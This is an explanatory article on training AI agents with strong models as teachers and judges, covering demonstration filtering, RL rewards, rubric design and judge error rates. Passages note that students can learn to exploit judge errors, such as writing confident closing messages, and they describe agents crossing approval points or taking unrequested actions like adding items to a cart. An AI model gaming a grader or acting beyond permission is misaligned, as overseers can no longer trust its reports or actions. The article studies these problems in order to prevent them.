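# Using a strong model to both demonstrate and grade agent tasks for reinforcement learning

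## What a teacher-judge pipeline is

A teacher-judge pipeline trains AI agents by using strong language models instead of people to demonstrate tasks and decide which attempts succeeded. An agent is a language model that looks at a screen or command line, chooses an action such as a click or a typed command, and repeats this after seeing the result. The strong model that demonstrates is the teacher, the weaker model in training is the student, and a language model that scores attempts is a judge. One model can be both teacher and judge. But many published pipelines split the roles between related or unrelated models, and many stop before reinforcement learning, so a result from one pipeline may not apply to another.

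### One booking, from task to training update

Suppose a developer wants a small model that can manage hotel bookings. If the model practised on a real hotel's website, it could cancel real bookings and charge real cards. So the developer builds a clone of the site, with its own database and invented guests, and runs it in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment that resets after every attempt. For *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) built six such replicas, including an email service and a calendar, so that agents could safely practise tasks that require a login and actions that can't be undone on a live site.

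The pipeline next needs a task, which another language model often writes. An example is "Move my stay from 20–25 December to 21–26 December and keep the same room." The teacher gets this sentence and a screenshot of the home page. It opens the list of bookings, finds the right one, picks the new dates, confirms the change and reports that it has finished. Software saves every screenshot, every action and the closing message. This record of one attempt is called a trajectory, or in many papers a rollout. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) defines a trajectory as an alternating series of screens and actions, with a handful of steps for filling in a form and hundreds for longer workflows.

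The teacher's closing message is weak evidence that it completed the task. The teacher may report success after changing the arrival date but not the departure date, or after making a second booking without cancelling the first. The judge therefore receives the task and some part of the trajectory, and returns a verdict, which in the simplest case is yes or no.

If the judge accepts the trajectory, it goes into the student's training set. Awadallah and colleagues split each accepted trajectory into single steps. At each step, the student sees the request and the history up to that point, and the training program adjusts the student's weights to make the teacher's next thought and action more probable. The pipeline can end here. If it continues, the student tries to change the booking in the sandbox, perhaps eight times, and the judge scores each attempt. The training program then makes the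 actions from the higher-scoring attempts more probable.

### Imitation, reinforcement learning and the two uses of a verdict

Learning from the teacher's trajectories is a form of imitation called supervised fine-tuning, in which the student has an example action to copy at every step. In reinforcement learning, the student makes its own attempt without being given the right actions, and receives a score, usually only at the end. The training method then has to determine which actions deserve the credit. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice, does this by scoring several attempts at the same task and comparing each score with the average.

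The judge's verdicts can be used in either kind of training. A developer can use them to filter the teacher's demonstrations, so that the student copies only the accepted ones. Generating many trajectories and keeping only those the judge accepts is called rejection sampling. The verdicts can also serve as rewards for the student's own attempts during training. An important practical difference is that a developer can read through a filtered data set before training starts, whereas reward verdicts take effect by the thousand on trajectories generated within the past hour.

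Recent web agents use judges to filter demonstrations, to reward the student's own attempts, or to do both. Awadallah and colleagues had GPT-5.4 demonstrate tasks, filtered the demonstrations with judges, and trained Qwen3.5 students of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters by imitation alone. *OpenWebRL* (2026) used GPT-4.1 to reward the student's own attempts in reinforcement learning. *Weblica* (2026) used one GPT-4o judge both to filter demonstrations by Qwen3-VL-32B-Instruct down to about 51,700 trajectories for imitation and to supply the reward in reinforcement learning. Its teacher and judge came from different companies, so the judge was not grading its own demonstrations.

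Reinforcement learning can help even when the teacher is good, partly because a student trained only by imitation can drift into situations the teacher never demonstrated. If the teacher never opens the wrong month in the calendar, the student sees no example of how to recover from that mistake. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agents that work through graphical interfaces, cites an older theoretical result that under pure imitation, the damage from small errors can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the number of steps. This matters more for a shopping list, which can take fifty steps, than for a booking change, which takes perhaps ten.

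The other reason is that a student trained by copying tends to stay below its teacher's level. In *Fara-1.5*, the GPT-5.4 teacher succeeded on 83.4% of tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a benchmark of 300 tasks on popular websites, while the largest student succeeded on 72.3%. Awadallah and colleagues treat the teacher's score as an approximate ceiling for this kind of training. Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling in principle. In *Orchard*, Peng, Yao and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter student to imitate about 400 teacher trajectories and then used reinforcement learning, with about 2,600 training tasks in total. They report that the student ended well above its 235-billion-parameter teacher. The two papers use different students and teachers, and the *Orchard* teacher may simply have been easier to beat, so the results show that a student can outperform its teacher but not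 how much reinforcement learning adds.

Imitation still usually comes first, because a student that never completes a booking change earns no reward, and the training method then has nothing to strengthen.

### Two ways for a verdict to be wrong

Suppose 10 of 20 attempts at the booking change succeed and 10 fail. A judge accepts 9 of the successful attempts and 3 of the failed ones. The 3 failed attempts it accepts are false positives, so its false-positive rate is 3 out of 10, or 30%. The successful attempt it rejects is a false negative, so its false-negative rate is 1 out of 10, or 10%. The purity of the accepted pile is the share of its attempts that succeeded, which is 9 out of 12, or 75%.

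The judge was right about 16 of the 20 attempts, an agreement of 80%. A stricter judge that accepted 6 of the good attempts, rejected the other 4, and accepted none of the bad ones would also be right about 16. An agreement figure, such as the 88% with human evaluators that *Weblica* reports, therefore does not by itself determine either error rate, and the two errors affect training differently. When the judge filters demonstrations, a false positive trains the student on a failed attempt, such as one that booked a second room, while a false negative mostly wastes the money spent on the attempt. In reinforcement learning, a false positive rewards the student for failing, and a false negative withholds the reward for a success.

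### Why developers use a judge

The reason developers give most often for using a model is the expense of human labor. Awadallah, Lara and colleagues (2025) note in *Fara-7B*, the imitation-only predecessor of *Fara-1.5*, that one computer task can take dozens of steps, and a person may have to annotate and explain most of them. Their automated pipeline produced verified trajectories for about $1 each. Most attempts at the harder tasks never reached the filter. On hotel tasks, 79% of attempts broke down on an error and about 20% finished or ran over budget, including the 13% that passed as successes.

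Human demonstrations are not reliably good either. In *Autonomous Evaluation and Refinement of Digital Agents*, Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of human demonstrations from a widely used data set of Android phone tasks. About 36% had failed because people stopped early, did the wrong task or got a detail wrong, so a pipeline built on human examples would need a grader too.

Reinforcement learning makes the labour problem much worse because the verdicts have to arrive during training. A typical *OpenWebRL* run made 43,200 calls to its GPT-4.1 judge for about $545, or a little over a cent per verdict. No human labeller works at that price or speed. To reduce this cost further, *OpenWebRL* trained an 8-billion-parameter judge on GPT-4.1's labels as a substitute.

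Cost alone does not explain why developers use a model as the judge, since a program is cheaper still. On the cloned hotel site, a program could look up the reservation in the database and compare the dates, but on a live site the developer cannot see the database and can only go by what appeared on the screen. Other tasks have no single right answer to test against, such as "What's the best new dive bar in Williamsburg?", one of the training tasks in *Fara-7B*. Even a plain request can be ambiguous. Rosset and colleagues ask whether a restaurant booking counts if the user named one reservation service and the agent used another. They assume that most users would be content, but such judgements about people are hard to write down in advance as rules for every task.

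### Origins, 2022 to 2024

The method began with chat assistants. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, replaced human labels for harmful answers with a model's own comparisons, but kept human labels for helpfulness. In the imitation stage, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers, and the rewrites were then used for training. In the second stage, a model compared pairs of answers against a short list of principles, and those comparisons were used to train a scoring model that supplied the reward. Bai and colleagues named this reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The following year, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences between chat answers more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with each other.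 They also found that a model that can do a task can't always grade it, because GPT-4 could be misled by a wrong answer to a maths problem that it solved correctly when asked separately. In a small test, it passed wrong answers in 14 of 20 trials, and in 3 of 20 when it was given a reference solution.

In April 2024, Pan and colleagues applied model judges to agent tasks. The judges agreed with handwritten tests or human verdicts on 74.4% to 92.9% of web and phone trajectories, depending on the model and the setting. They then used one judge to filter training data that came from the student's own attempts rather than a teacher's. The agent completed 8 of 52 iPhone tasks before this training, 11 after training on all its own attempts, and 14 after training only on the steps that the judge approved. The numbers are small, but a larger Android experiment showed the same pattern (15, about 19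 and 26 of 96 tasks), and comparing the results with and without the filter isolates its effect. By June, *DigiRL* (Bai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) had used a similar evaluator, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, to provide the reward in reinforcement learning. Its 1.3-billion-parameter phone agent improved from 17.7% success after imitating human demonstrations to 67.2%. Filtered imitation of the agent's own attempts, the older method, reached 57.8%, so most of the gain seems to have come from training on fresh, judged attempts, and a smaller part from the reinforcement learning method.

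Since then, stronger commercial models have taken over as teachers, agents have begun training on cloned sites as well as the live web, and research groups have started to build and test judges as separate systems. The judge's verdict still has the same two uses.

### What the method assumes

A developer who trains on a judge's verdicts assumes that the judge has enough evidence, makes few errors and no systematic ones, and stays accurate as the student changes.

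A judge needs enough evidence to detect a failure. If it sees only the confirmation page, for example, it cannot tell that the old booking still exists. Designs differ a good deal in what they show the judge, and these three each omit something that could reveal a failure. Pan and colleagues mostly showed their evaluators the last screenshot and the list of actions. Rosset and colleagues report that the judge of the WebVoyager benchmark gets the screenshots and the agent's final answer but not the full list of actions, and that WebJudge, the judge for Online-Mind2Web, gets the actions and a selection of screenshots but not the final answer.

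A judge should make few errors, and those errors should not follow a pattern. Rosset and colleagues measured false-positive rates of at least 45% for the WebVoyager judge and at least 22% for WebJudge, compared with nearly zero for their own judge. They also built the benchmark, so the size of the gap warrants some caution. Random mistakes partly cancel out over thousands of trajectories, but a judge that always accepts a confident closing message trains the student to write confident closing messages. Early judges made systematic errors of this kind. When Zheng and colleagues padded chat answers by repeating the answers' lists in different words, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 91.3% of cases, and GPT-4 did in 8.7%.

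A judge that supplies the reward needs to stay accurate as the student changes. Developers check a judge against people on trajectories from a particular agent at a particular time. *DigiRL*, for instance, reports an average error of 2.8% against human verdicts. Reinforcement learning then changes the agent by favouring whatever the judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake, so the student's later attempts may be unlike anything in the sample that people checked. This hardly matters when the judge only filters a fixed teacher's demonstrations. Hu and colleagues describe one remedy, which is to keep retraining the scoring model on the student's latest attempts, but they still list the robustness of judges under sustained training as an open problem.

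## How the teacher produces demonstrations

Microsoft's Fara-1.5 pipeline (June 2026) is a good example because its student models learned only by imitation. Their ability to use websites therefore depends heavily on which tasks the pipeline invented, how the teacher solved them and which solutions the judges accepted. About 85% of the training data came from this process. Most of the rest taught the students to locate items on a screen and to answer questions about images.

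### Inventing the tasks

For live websites, Awadallah and colleagues start from a large index of public web addresses and briefly summarize what each site offers. Software then randomly selects the properties of a task, including its difficulty (from under five steps to more than fifty), its phrasing and whether it is possible. A language model reads the summary, picks a plausible goal and type of user, and writes the request. One request was "i need a free biology textbook pdf on OpenStax". Another was to compare three suitcases and put the best value in the cart, but stop before checkout. Selecting the properties with software lets the developers control the mix of tasks, because a language model choosing them on its own would probably produce only a few kinds.

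A fixed check removes malformed requests, and a judge removes those with no real subject or clear goal. Vague requests stay in if a real person might make them. Awadallah and colleagues found that, without screening of this kind, up to 29% of the tasks proposed for the earlier Fara-7B were impossible to complete or check. Some asked the agent to make a phone call, and others asked it to book a flight without naming a destination.

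The six cloned sites take more preparation. To make one, people record themselves using a real application of the same kind. A coding agent writes a working copy from the recordings, and human reviewers send it back for repairs, typically three to five times. The developers also fill each clone's database with consistent invented data. The email clone, for example, holds the inbox of an employee at a small IT firm, with recurring colleagues and matching calendar invitations. The model that writes the tasks can query this database, so it can base a task on a message that exists and store the correct result in advance.

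To test whether skill learned on cloned sites carries over to real ones, Awadallah and colleagues copied four sites from the WebVoyager benchmark, trained a 9-billion-parameter student on demonstrations from the copies, and tested it on the live originals. The student succeeded on 83.4% of tasks, compared with 73.4% for a control student trained only on a small amount of data from unrelated sites. Because the control had less training overall, some of the ten-point difference may come from the amount of training rather than from the copied sites.

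### One teacher in place of two agents

The Fara-1.5 teacher is GPT-5.4 running in a loop with tools that mirror the student's actions. The earlier Fara-7B teacher consisted of two agents. An orchestrator wrote a plan, checked after each step whether the last action had worked or the attempt was repeating itself, and issued the next instruction. A second agent operated the browser.

Replacing the team with a single GPT-5.4 agent raised success on Online-Mind2Web from 67% to 83%. Awadallah and colleagues made the change for two reasons. The student will work alone, so a lone agent's demonstrations are closer to its situation than those of the old browser agent, which reacted to instructions the student would never receive. Using a single agent also makes it easy to switch to a newer model without redesigning a team around it.

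The underlying model changed along with the number of agents, so the 16-point gain is not evidence that one agent is better than two. An earlier experiment suggests the model matters a great deal. While developing the two-agent team, Awadallah and colleagues raised its WebVoyager success rate from 33% to 60%, and about half of that improvement came from using stronger models to control the browser. The rest came from showing the agents more of their history and handling browser errors better.

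### Why the teacher may not take shortcuts

A strong model can often skip most of a website. Many travel sites encode a search in the web address, so a teacher that knows the format could type an address containing the city, dates and number of guests, and go straight to the results. Awadallah and colleagues forbid this. Smaller models find such addresses hard to compose, and the student never sees how to use the date picker. A student trained on these trajectories might well learn to type plausible addresses that don't work.

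An action is worth copying only if the student could have chosen it with the inputs and actions available to it. The old browser agent in Fara-7B picked numbered elements from a structured description of the page, but the student receives only screenshots. The pipeline therefore converted each choice into the screen coordinates of the element's centre.

*AgenticRoboRL* (2026) compares two ways of handling the same mismatch in robotics, where some of the teacher's responses relied on memory that the student lacked. Leaving those responses out of the training targets raised a 9-billion-parameter planner's success rate on a set of simulated robot tasks from 18.1% to 55.2%. Rewriting them and keeping only the rewrites that a judge accepted raised it to 64.6%. The rewritten data set was larger, but it still gave a higher success rate after a similar number of training updates, 60.2% compared with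 55.2%. The two data sets also differ in content and coverage, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of rewriting.

### The simulated user

People often leave out information the agent needs, so the teacher asks a question and another language model, playing the user, replies. Once the teacher judges the task complete, the simulated user can accept the result or add a related request, such as checking whether the headphones the teacher just found are available on Amazon. Most of the multi-turn conversations in the training data come from these follow-ups.

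On a live site, an obliging simulated user could approve a real purchase, so a separate model checks each of the teacher's questions before the simulator answers. Questions about sorting, filtering or preferences go through. If the teacher asks about logging in, paying, posting or a final booking step, the pipeline stops the attempt and discards it. The live-site data therefore contains few examples of what to do after the user approves such a step, and those examples have to come from the cloned sites.

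### Three filters

Each finished trajectory must pass separate checks for correctness, efficiency and proper deference to the user.

On live sites, the correctness judge scores the trajectory against a rubric, a list of criteria written for that task, and the pipeline requires a score of at least 0.8 out of 1. On the clones, the pipeline instead checks the change in the database or compares the teacher's answer with the stored one.

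The efficiency judge checks for loops and unnecessary actions and rates each attempt from 1 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. A teacher might open the same booking page three times before changing the dates correctly. That attempt succeeds, but a student that copies it will be slow and expensive to run.

The last filter concerns critical points, where the agent should stop and consult the user because it lacks either information or permission for an irreversible action. A judge classifies each task by whether the user has given permission, specified the task fully and supplied the necessary personal details. If the user asks only for a standard room from 20 to 25 December, the agent should fill in the dates, ask for the guest's details and then ask for permission before submitting. If the request already includes the details and permission, the agent can submit without pausing. The filter rejects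 any trajectory that crosses a critical point without approval. Fara-7B never went past critical points, so it had no examples of finishing a purchase that the user had approved.

The 0.8 threshold on live sites applies to a process score, which measures how well the teacher carried out the steps, rather than an outcome score, which measures whether it reached the goal. On WebTailBench, the group's own benchmark of 609 everyday web tasks, the GPT-5.4 teacher passed 79.6% of tasks on process, at the same 0.8 threshold, but only 57.4% on outcome. At least 22 of every 100 attempts therefore passed on process but failed on outcome, which is more than a quarter of all process passes. The training tasks are different and the other two filters remove some of these cases, but the students were probably still trained on a fair number of demonstrations that failed to complete the task.

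### How close the students come

Awadallah and colleagues trained students of three sizes on the same data. These are their success rates, in per cent, next to the teacher's.

| Model | Online-Mind2Web | WebVoyager | WebTailBench, process | WebTailBench, outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 4 billion parameters | 57.3 | 80.8 | 60.3 | 27.4 |
| Student, 9 billion | 63.4 | 86.6 | 64.5 | 32.3 |
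| Student, 27 billion | 72.3 | 89.3 | 72.9 | 40.2 |
| GPT-5.4 teacher | 83.4 | 93.4 | 79.6 | 57.4 |

The largest student gets 92% of the teacher's process score on WebTailBench but only 70% of its outcome score. It has learned to take sensible steps better than it has learned to reach the correct outcome. On new tasks inside the six clones, the 9-billion-parameter student scored 71.8% and the teacher 79.4%. Fara-7B, which had never trained on the clones, scored 18.8%.

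Language models also scored the three benchmarks in the table: GPT-4o for WebVoyager, o4-mini for Online-Mind2Web, and GPT-5.2 together with o4-mini for WebTailBench. The WebTailBench judge comes from the same work as the correctness filter for live sites, so the students' training favoured behaviour that this kind of judge accepts. The absolute scores may be too high. Fara-7B scored 73.5% on WebVoyager when graded by GPT-4o, but 62% in a separate run graded by human annotators at Browserbase, a company that hosts browsers for agents. The annotators' figures were lower for the other models too, so the ranking of models may be more reliable than the percentages.

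### What the filter is worth

*daVinci-Agency* (2026) tests filtering more directly. GLM-4.6 was teacher, judge and student, and the training was again imitation only. Each task was a chain of up to five related code changes that human developers had made to public software projects. The agent had to reproduce the changes from a description, carrying its own code from one stage to the next. The judge compared the agent's code with the developers' code and gave it a score from 0 to 1. The agent could revise its work up to three times using the judge's comments before rejection sampling discarded any attempt still below 0.8.

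GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 across five benchmarks before training. Training on its own unfiltered attempts lowered the average to 0.205, while training on filtered attempts raised it to 0.421. Both training sets had 1,181 queries, so the number of queries does not explain the difference. The largest drop was on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software repairs, where the score fell from 0.608 to 0.090 without the filter and rose to 0.618 with it.

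The filter helped mainly by preventing harm. The net improvement over the untrained model was 0.016, and it came from one scientific coding benchmark, where the score rose from 0.062 to 0.169. The average of the other four fell slightly. The judge's task was also easier than in Fara-1.5, because it could compare each attempt with a human solution.

Demonstrations can be useful for training even without being checked for success. For *OpenThoughts-Agent*, Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) built a data set of 100,000 demonstrations of coding and command-line work without checking whether the attempts had succeeded. They removed only trajectories with fewer than five turns. A 32-billion-parameter student trained on this set averaged 44.8% over seven benchmarks, compared with 40.9% for the best earlier model trained on open data.

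A plausible explanation is the gap in ability between teacher and student. Raoof and colleagues used GLM-4.7 to teach much weaker Qwen3 models, and a strong model's failed attempt can still contain many steps that a weak model would benefit from copying. GLM-4.6 could not benefit in this way from its own failures. Neither paper tests this explanation, and the tasks also differ, so it is only a guess.

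### What else in the data matters

Raoof and colleagues ran more than 100 controlled experiments on the ingredients of a training set. For each variant, they generated 10,000 trajectories, trained an 8-billion-parameter student to imitate them, and tested the student on three benchmarks. Programs scored the benchmarks, so the comparisons don't depend on a judge's opinion.

The source of the tasks made the biggest difference. Across 95 sources, the student's success on a 100-task sample of SWE-bench ranged from 0% to 32.3%. Training on synthetic software repairs gave the best results on that sample, while training on questions from a computing help forum gave the best results on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. Mixing the top four sources gave better all-round results than using only the best. Choosing tasks that drew longer answers from GPT-5, a rough sign of difficulty,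 added about 3 points over choosing at random. Having a language model rewrite the tasks to make them harder did not reliably help.

The model with the best benchmark scores is not always the best teacher. Developers can easily compare candidate teachers by these scores. Pi, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities*, checked DeepSeek-V3.2 on maths, programming and software repair benchmarks and described its performance as reasonable. But of the five teachers that Raoof and colleagues compared, GPT-5.3-Codex was the worst, although it had the best benchmark scores. Its students averaged 11.9%, against 18.2% for students of GLM-4.7. The experiment doesn't show why. Perhaps GPT-5.3-Codex's solutions were too terse or too clever for an 8-billion-parameter student to imitate, which would fit with the ban on shortcuts in Fara-1.5.

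Longer trajectories seem to be useful in themselves. Raoof and colleagues got an average of 19.9% when they kept only trajectories of at least five turns, compared with 18.4% when they instead removed attempts that had run out of time. The advantage remained when they matched the total amount of training text.

When the data set was enlarged by having the teacher attempt the same tasks again, progress levelled off between about 32,000 and 100,000 trajectories. Rewording the tasks from the smallest source, which turned 997 questions into more than 21,000 variants, allowed progress to continue. The underlying problems were the same, so even superficial variety helped at this scale, although rewording had not improved the smaller 10,000-trajectory sets.

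### The teacher's ceiling

The filter keeps only successful attempts, so a task the teacher never solves gives the student nothing to imitate. GPT-5.4 fails 43% of WebTailBench tasks by the outcome measure. It will solve some of these with repeated attempts, but a student trained only by imitation is unlikely to learn the rest.

The teacher's average performance is not a strict limit on the quality of its demonstrations, because a filter keeps its better attempts. A model can therefore improve by training on its own filtered attempts. In the main experiment of *daVinci-Agency*, GLM-4.6 trained on 239 of its own long, accepted trajectories, and its average score on six benchmarks rose from 0.441 to 0.475. Much of that gain may have come from the human reference solutions and the rounds of revision, which gave the pipeline information that the model did not have when it began the task.

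How far reinforcement learning can raise a student above this level depends on the imitation that precedes it. Raoof and colleagues tested this with an 8-billion-parameter model, using programs as graders. Reinforcement learning raised the untrained agent's average over three benchmarks from 2.7% to only 3.6%, but raised that of a student that had already imitated GLM-4.7 from 15.1% to 21.7%. A comparable student trained only by imitation, on 10,000 demonstrations, reached 15.9%.

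### Why long tasks go missing

The demonstrations that remain after filtering are generally easier than the tasks the developers set out to teach. Fara-7B (Awadallah et al.) reports how many attempts were lost for each kind of task. The second column gives the average number of actions in a successful attempt. The "finished" column includes attempts that ran out of steps, which count as failures.

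| Task | Actions | Finished | Accepted | Trajectories used in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks found by exploring random sites | 5.1 | 46% | 43% | 80,800 |
| Shopping for one item | 10.2 | 25% | 9% | 3,600 |
| Flights | 21.3 | 16% | 3% | 1,700 |
| Price comparison | 32.1 | 37% | 33% | 1,200 |
| Shopping lists of 3–7 items | 50.6 | 35% | 21% | 1,700 |

As with the hotel bookings, most attempts in every row never reached a judge. Among those that finished, 43 out of 46 passed for the short exploratory tasks, but only 21 out of 35 passed for the shopping lists, partly because the agent got stuck in loops. A further check removed up to 25% of completed shopping-list attempts for repetition, compared with 7.5% of completed single-item attempts.

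Task length only partly explains the pass rates. Price comparisons are long but passed at a high rate, while single-item shopping tasks are short but few passed. Unreliable browser sessions partly explain the low rate. When the developers ran the single-item tasks through Browserbase, the accepted share rose from 9% to 35%.

Short tasks dominate the final data mainly because the developers attempted more of them, and only partly because of the filter. The exploratory tasks in the table outnumber the shopping lists by almost 50 to 1, but their acceptance rate is only about twice as high, so the developers must have attempted something like 20 times as many exploratory tasks as shopping lists. Exploring random sites is a cheap way to generate tasks, and it tends to generate simple ones. The average trajectory in the full training set had 6.9 steps, roughly a quarter as many as a hotel booking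 took.

Fara-1.5 partly controls the mix of tasks by setting each task's difficulty before a model writes it and by tracking which tasks are proposed. This corrects the proposals, but filters applied later can skew the mix again. An efficiency filter might worsen the skew, because a long attempt has more chances to include a wasted click.

Losing the long attempts hurts performance. *daVinci-Agency* had its agent complete more of each chain of code changes, which lengthened the successful trajectories from an average of about 59,000 tokens (word fragments) to 85,000. Scores on two benchmarks then rose by up to 8% in relative terms. Longer chains might have helped further, but the pipeline stopped at five code changes because the agent's success rate was too low to continue.

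## How the judge scores a trajectory

A judge of web tasks may have to reduce fifty screenshots and a long list of actions to one verdict. Its accuracy depends partly on its underlying model, but also on what evidence the model receives and how the developers split the question into smaller ones. Rosset and colleagues split it further than most in the Universal Verifier, their web-task judge, which runs on GPT-5.2.

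### The Universal Verifier, step by step

One example task was to find the best men's face wash according to GQ or Men's Health and buy it on Amazon. A model first reads the task, without the trajectory, and writes a rubric that sets a maximum number of points for each criterion. For this task, the criteria were identifying the face wash, finding it on Amazon, and taking the purchase up to the critical point without crossing it. The judge then provisionally scores the trajectory using only the text of the agent's actions.

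Next, the judge rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion. In the face wash trajectory, the last screenshot scored 0 for identifying the product, 6 for finding it and 10 for the purchase. For each criterion, a program keeps the few highest-rated screenshots and breaks ties in favour of later ones, which show a more recent state of the page. The judge can therefore consider an error message that appears once in the middle of a long attempt, which it would miss if it read only the last few screenshots.

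Another round of model calls extracts what each of these screenshots shows about its criterion. The judge can then use that evidence to decide which conditional criteria apply. For example, if the user wants organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the shop has none, the model that writes the rubric cannot know beforehand which criterion will apply. The judge also checks the rubric's other assumptions against what the agent found.

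The judge then rescores the whole rubric with the screenshots, trusting them over the agent's account when the two conflict. The face wash agent lost a point for copying the brand name Cardon as "Caron". The first pass leaves out the screenshots because a model that can see them may unwittingly fill in support for claims the agent had no basis for. A difference between the two passes marks a claim to check. In another trajectory, the agent reported that a model had improved an image-captioning score by 6.2%, but the page it had read gave 2.8%.

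Missing evidence needs more careful rules. An agent may report that a business has no online booking if it looked through the pages and found none. But an agent that names the top hockey team in a conference after checking only one of its divisions fails, because it skipped evidence it should have known existed.

A separate pass checks for side effects that nobody requested, since no rubric can list every possible mistake. For example, one agent was asked only to compare shipping options for a car part, but it added the part to the shopping cart. Finally, the judge decides whether a reasonable user would consider the task done and classifies any failures for the developers.

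Judging a typical trajectory with 47 screenshots and three criteria took 65 model calls. Of these, 47 were for rating the screenshots, which a smaller model can do. At that rate, the 43,200 verdicts in an *OpenWebRL* training run would need about 2.8 million calls. Using this many calls per trajectory is practical for filtering a fixed set of demonstrations, but much harder to justify for computing rewards during training.

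### Process and outcome

The Universal Verifier returns an outcome score, which is simply success or failure, and a process score between 0 and 1:

process score = points earned ÷ points available, counting only the criteria that apply

In an invented example, a user asks an agent to book the cheapest double room with breakfast at a certain hotel, and gives it the guest's details and permission to book. The agent overlooks the breakfast filter and reads the rooms one by one, but picks the right one. On the last page, the site requires a CAPTCHA, a test to block automated visitors. The agent reports this and stops.

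| Criterion | Points available | Points earned |
|---|---|---|
| Search the right hotel and dates | 3 | 3 |
| Identify the cheapest room with breakfast | 4 | 3 |
| Complete the booking | 3 | 3 |
| If no room includes breakfast, tell the user | 2 | does not apply |

The agent gets full points for the booking because it did what it could and reported the obstacle honestly. Its process score is 9 ÷ 10 = 0.9, above the pass mark of 0.8. The outcome is a failure because the user has no room. If the judge had counted the two points that did not apply, the process score would have been 9 ÷ 12 = 0.75, and the attempt would have failed on both measures.

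Rosset and colleagues sort causes of failure by whether the agent could have avoided them. CAPTCHAs, sold-out dates and discontinued products don't lower its process score, but choosing the wrong product, inventing information or giving up after one try does. An outcome score alone would treat a blocked booking the same as one for the wrong week, and if there were only a process score, an agent would get credit for effort even when the user ended up with nothing.

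The two scores can disagree when the environment blocks the agent or when the agent makes a mistake that loses few process points. The summary of typical cases includes only the first kind of disagreement. An unrequested purchase almost always makes the outcome a failure, but it only partly reduces the process score, so an otherwise good attempt could stay above 0.8. Such a mistake can look small. In one real trajectory, the agent had to find the cheapest certified used Porsche 911 that met several conditions. It set the right filters but chose a car although a cheaper one was visible in the results, and a human annotator at first gave it credit for the careful search. Some of the Fara-1.5 demonstrations that passed the process filter without reaching the goal were probably honest reports of a blocked site, which are worth copying, but others may have contained mistakes like the one in the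 Porsche search.

### How rubrics go wrong

Flaws in the rubric carry into every later step of scoring. Rosset and colleagues estimate that about half of their judge's gains in agreement with people came from better rubrics, though they did not run a controlled test of this.

Language models tend to invent requirements when they write rubrics, which mostly produces false negatives. For one task, the agent had to find a concert in Nashville on Eventbrite and then find songs by the performers on Spotify. An early rubric also required ticket prices, a link to the event and links to the songs, so the agent earned 5 of 9 points and failed. The improved rubric left out those extra requirements, and the agent passed with 5 of 6 points, a score of 0.83.

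Rubrics can also penalise one error several times. In one task, an agent had to find the net worth of whichever member of two boy bands had the longest surname, and it picked Timberlake instead of Kirkpatrick. A careless rubric would deduct points for the wrong name and again for the wrong net worth. The Universal Verifier deducts points only for the name, and grades the later search on whether it was reasonable given what the agent believed. This is a fairer measure of the agent's work, but it can give a wrong answer a rather high process score, so the method needs the separate outcome score to catch the error.

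In early versions, one model call both wrote the rubric and scored the trajectory. The model wrote lenient criteria that it could see the agent had met, which produced false positives. Writing the rubric from the task alone removes this problem, but the rubric then can't take into account what happens during the trajectory. Conditional criteria, which count only if their condition is met, partly solve this. One task asked for the price of a window seat on a direct AirAsia flight, if there was one. There was, and the agent earned 1 of the 4 points for reporting the price, for a total of 10 out of 13, or 0.77. If there had been no direct flight, that criterion would not have counted and the agent would have scored 9 out of 9.

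Some rubrics test a related quantity instead of the one in the task. For a task about how many people work remotely, a model might write a criterion about the number of remote job advertisements, and an agent that counted advertisements would pass. An automated research agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 found this fault while tuning the judge's prompts and added a rule that criteria must test the exact quantity in the task.

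### What simpler judges read

The WebVoyager judge decides whether the agent succeeded, without a rubric, from a single prompt containing the screenshots and the agent's final answer. If there are too many screenshots, the prompt includes only the most recent, 30 by default. In a long trajectory, the important screenshot is therefore either buried among dozens of others or dropped.

*An Illusion of Progress?* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2025) introduces WebJudge, which is designed to avoid this overload. A model lists the key points of the task, then describes each screenshot and rates its relevance from 1 to 5. The final call receives the key points, the list of actions and only the screenshots rated above a threshold. The key points resemble a rubric without point values. But WebJudge rates each screenshot against the whole task, whereas the Universal Verifier rates it against each criterion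 and is therefore more likely to keep a screenshot that bears only on a minor requirement. To save money, Xue and colleagues also trained a 7-billion-parameter model to select the screenshots, which leaves two calls to a larger model per trajectory.

WebJudge ignores the agent's final answer because some agents don't give one and the answers often contain false claims. This is a drawback when the task is to give the user an answer. In one trajectory that Rosset and colleagues examined, the agent found the names of the Brooklyn neighbourhood maps on the transit authority's website but never passed them on to the user. A judge that doesn't read the final answer is likely to miss this. The WebVoyager judge doesn't get the list of actions, so it has to infer from the images what the agent clicked and typed. Neither judge needs the agent's private reasoning.

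### Judges that inspect the end state

All these judges work from a recording, so they can't tell whether the old hotel booking still exists unless the agent looked. *VeriCUA* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) lets the judge send a second agent into the sandbox, as the first agent left it, to check.

The Judge reads the actions and the latest screenshots, writes three to five checks, and marks each as satisfied, violated or unresolved. The verdict is success if every check is satisfied, failure if any is violated, and "uncertain" otherwise. When the verdict is uncertain, the Judge passes the unresolved checks to a second agent, called the Probe. The Probe can take up to 15 actions, such as opening a menu or scrolling, and returns updated marks with supporting screenshots. The Judge can use the Probe at most twice. The Probe is told not to change anything or repair the work, but its actions can still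 alter the state of the machine.

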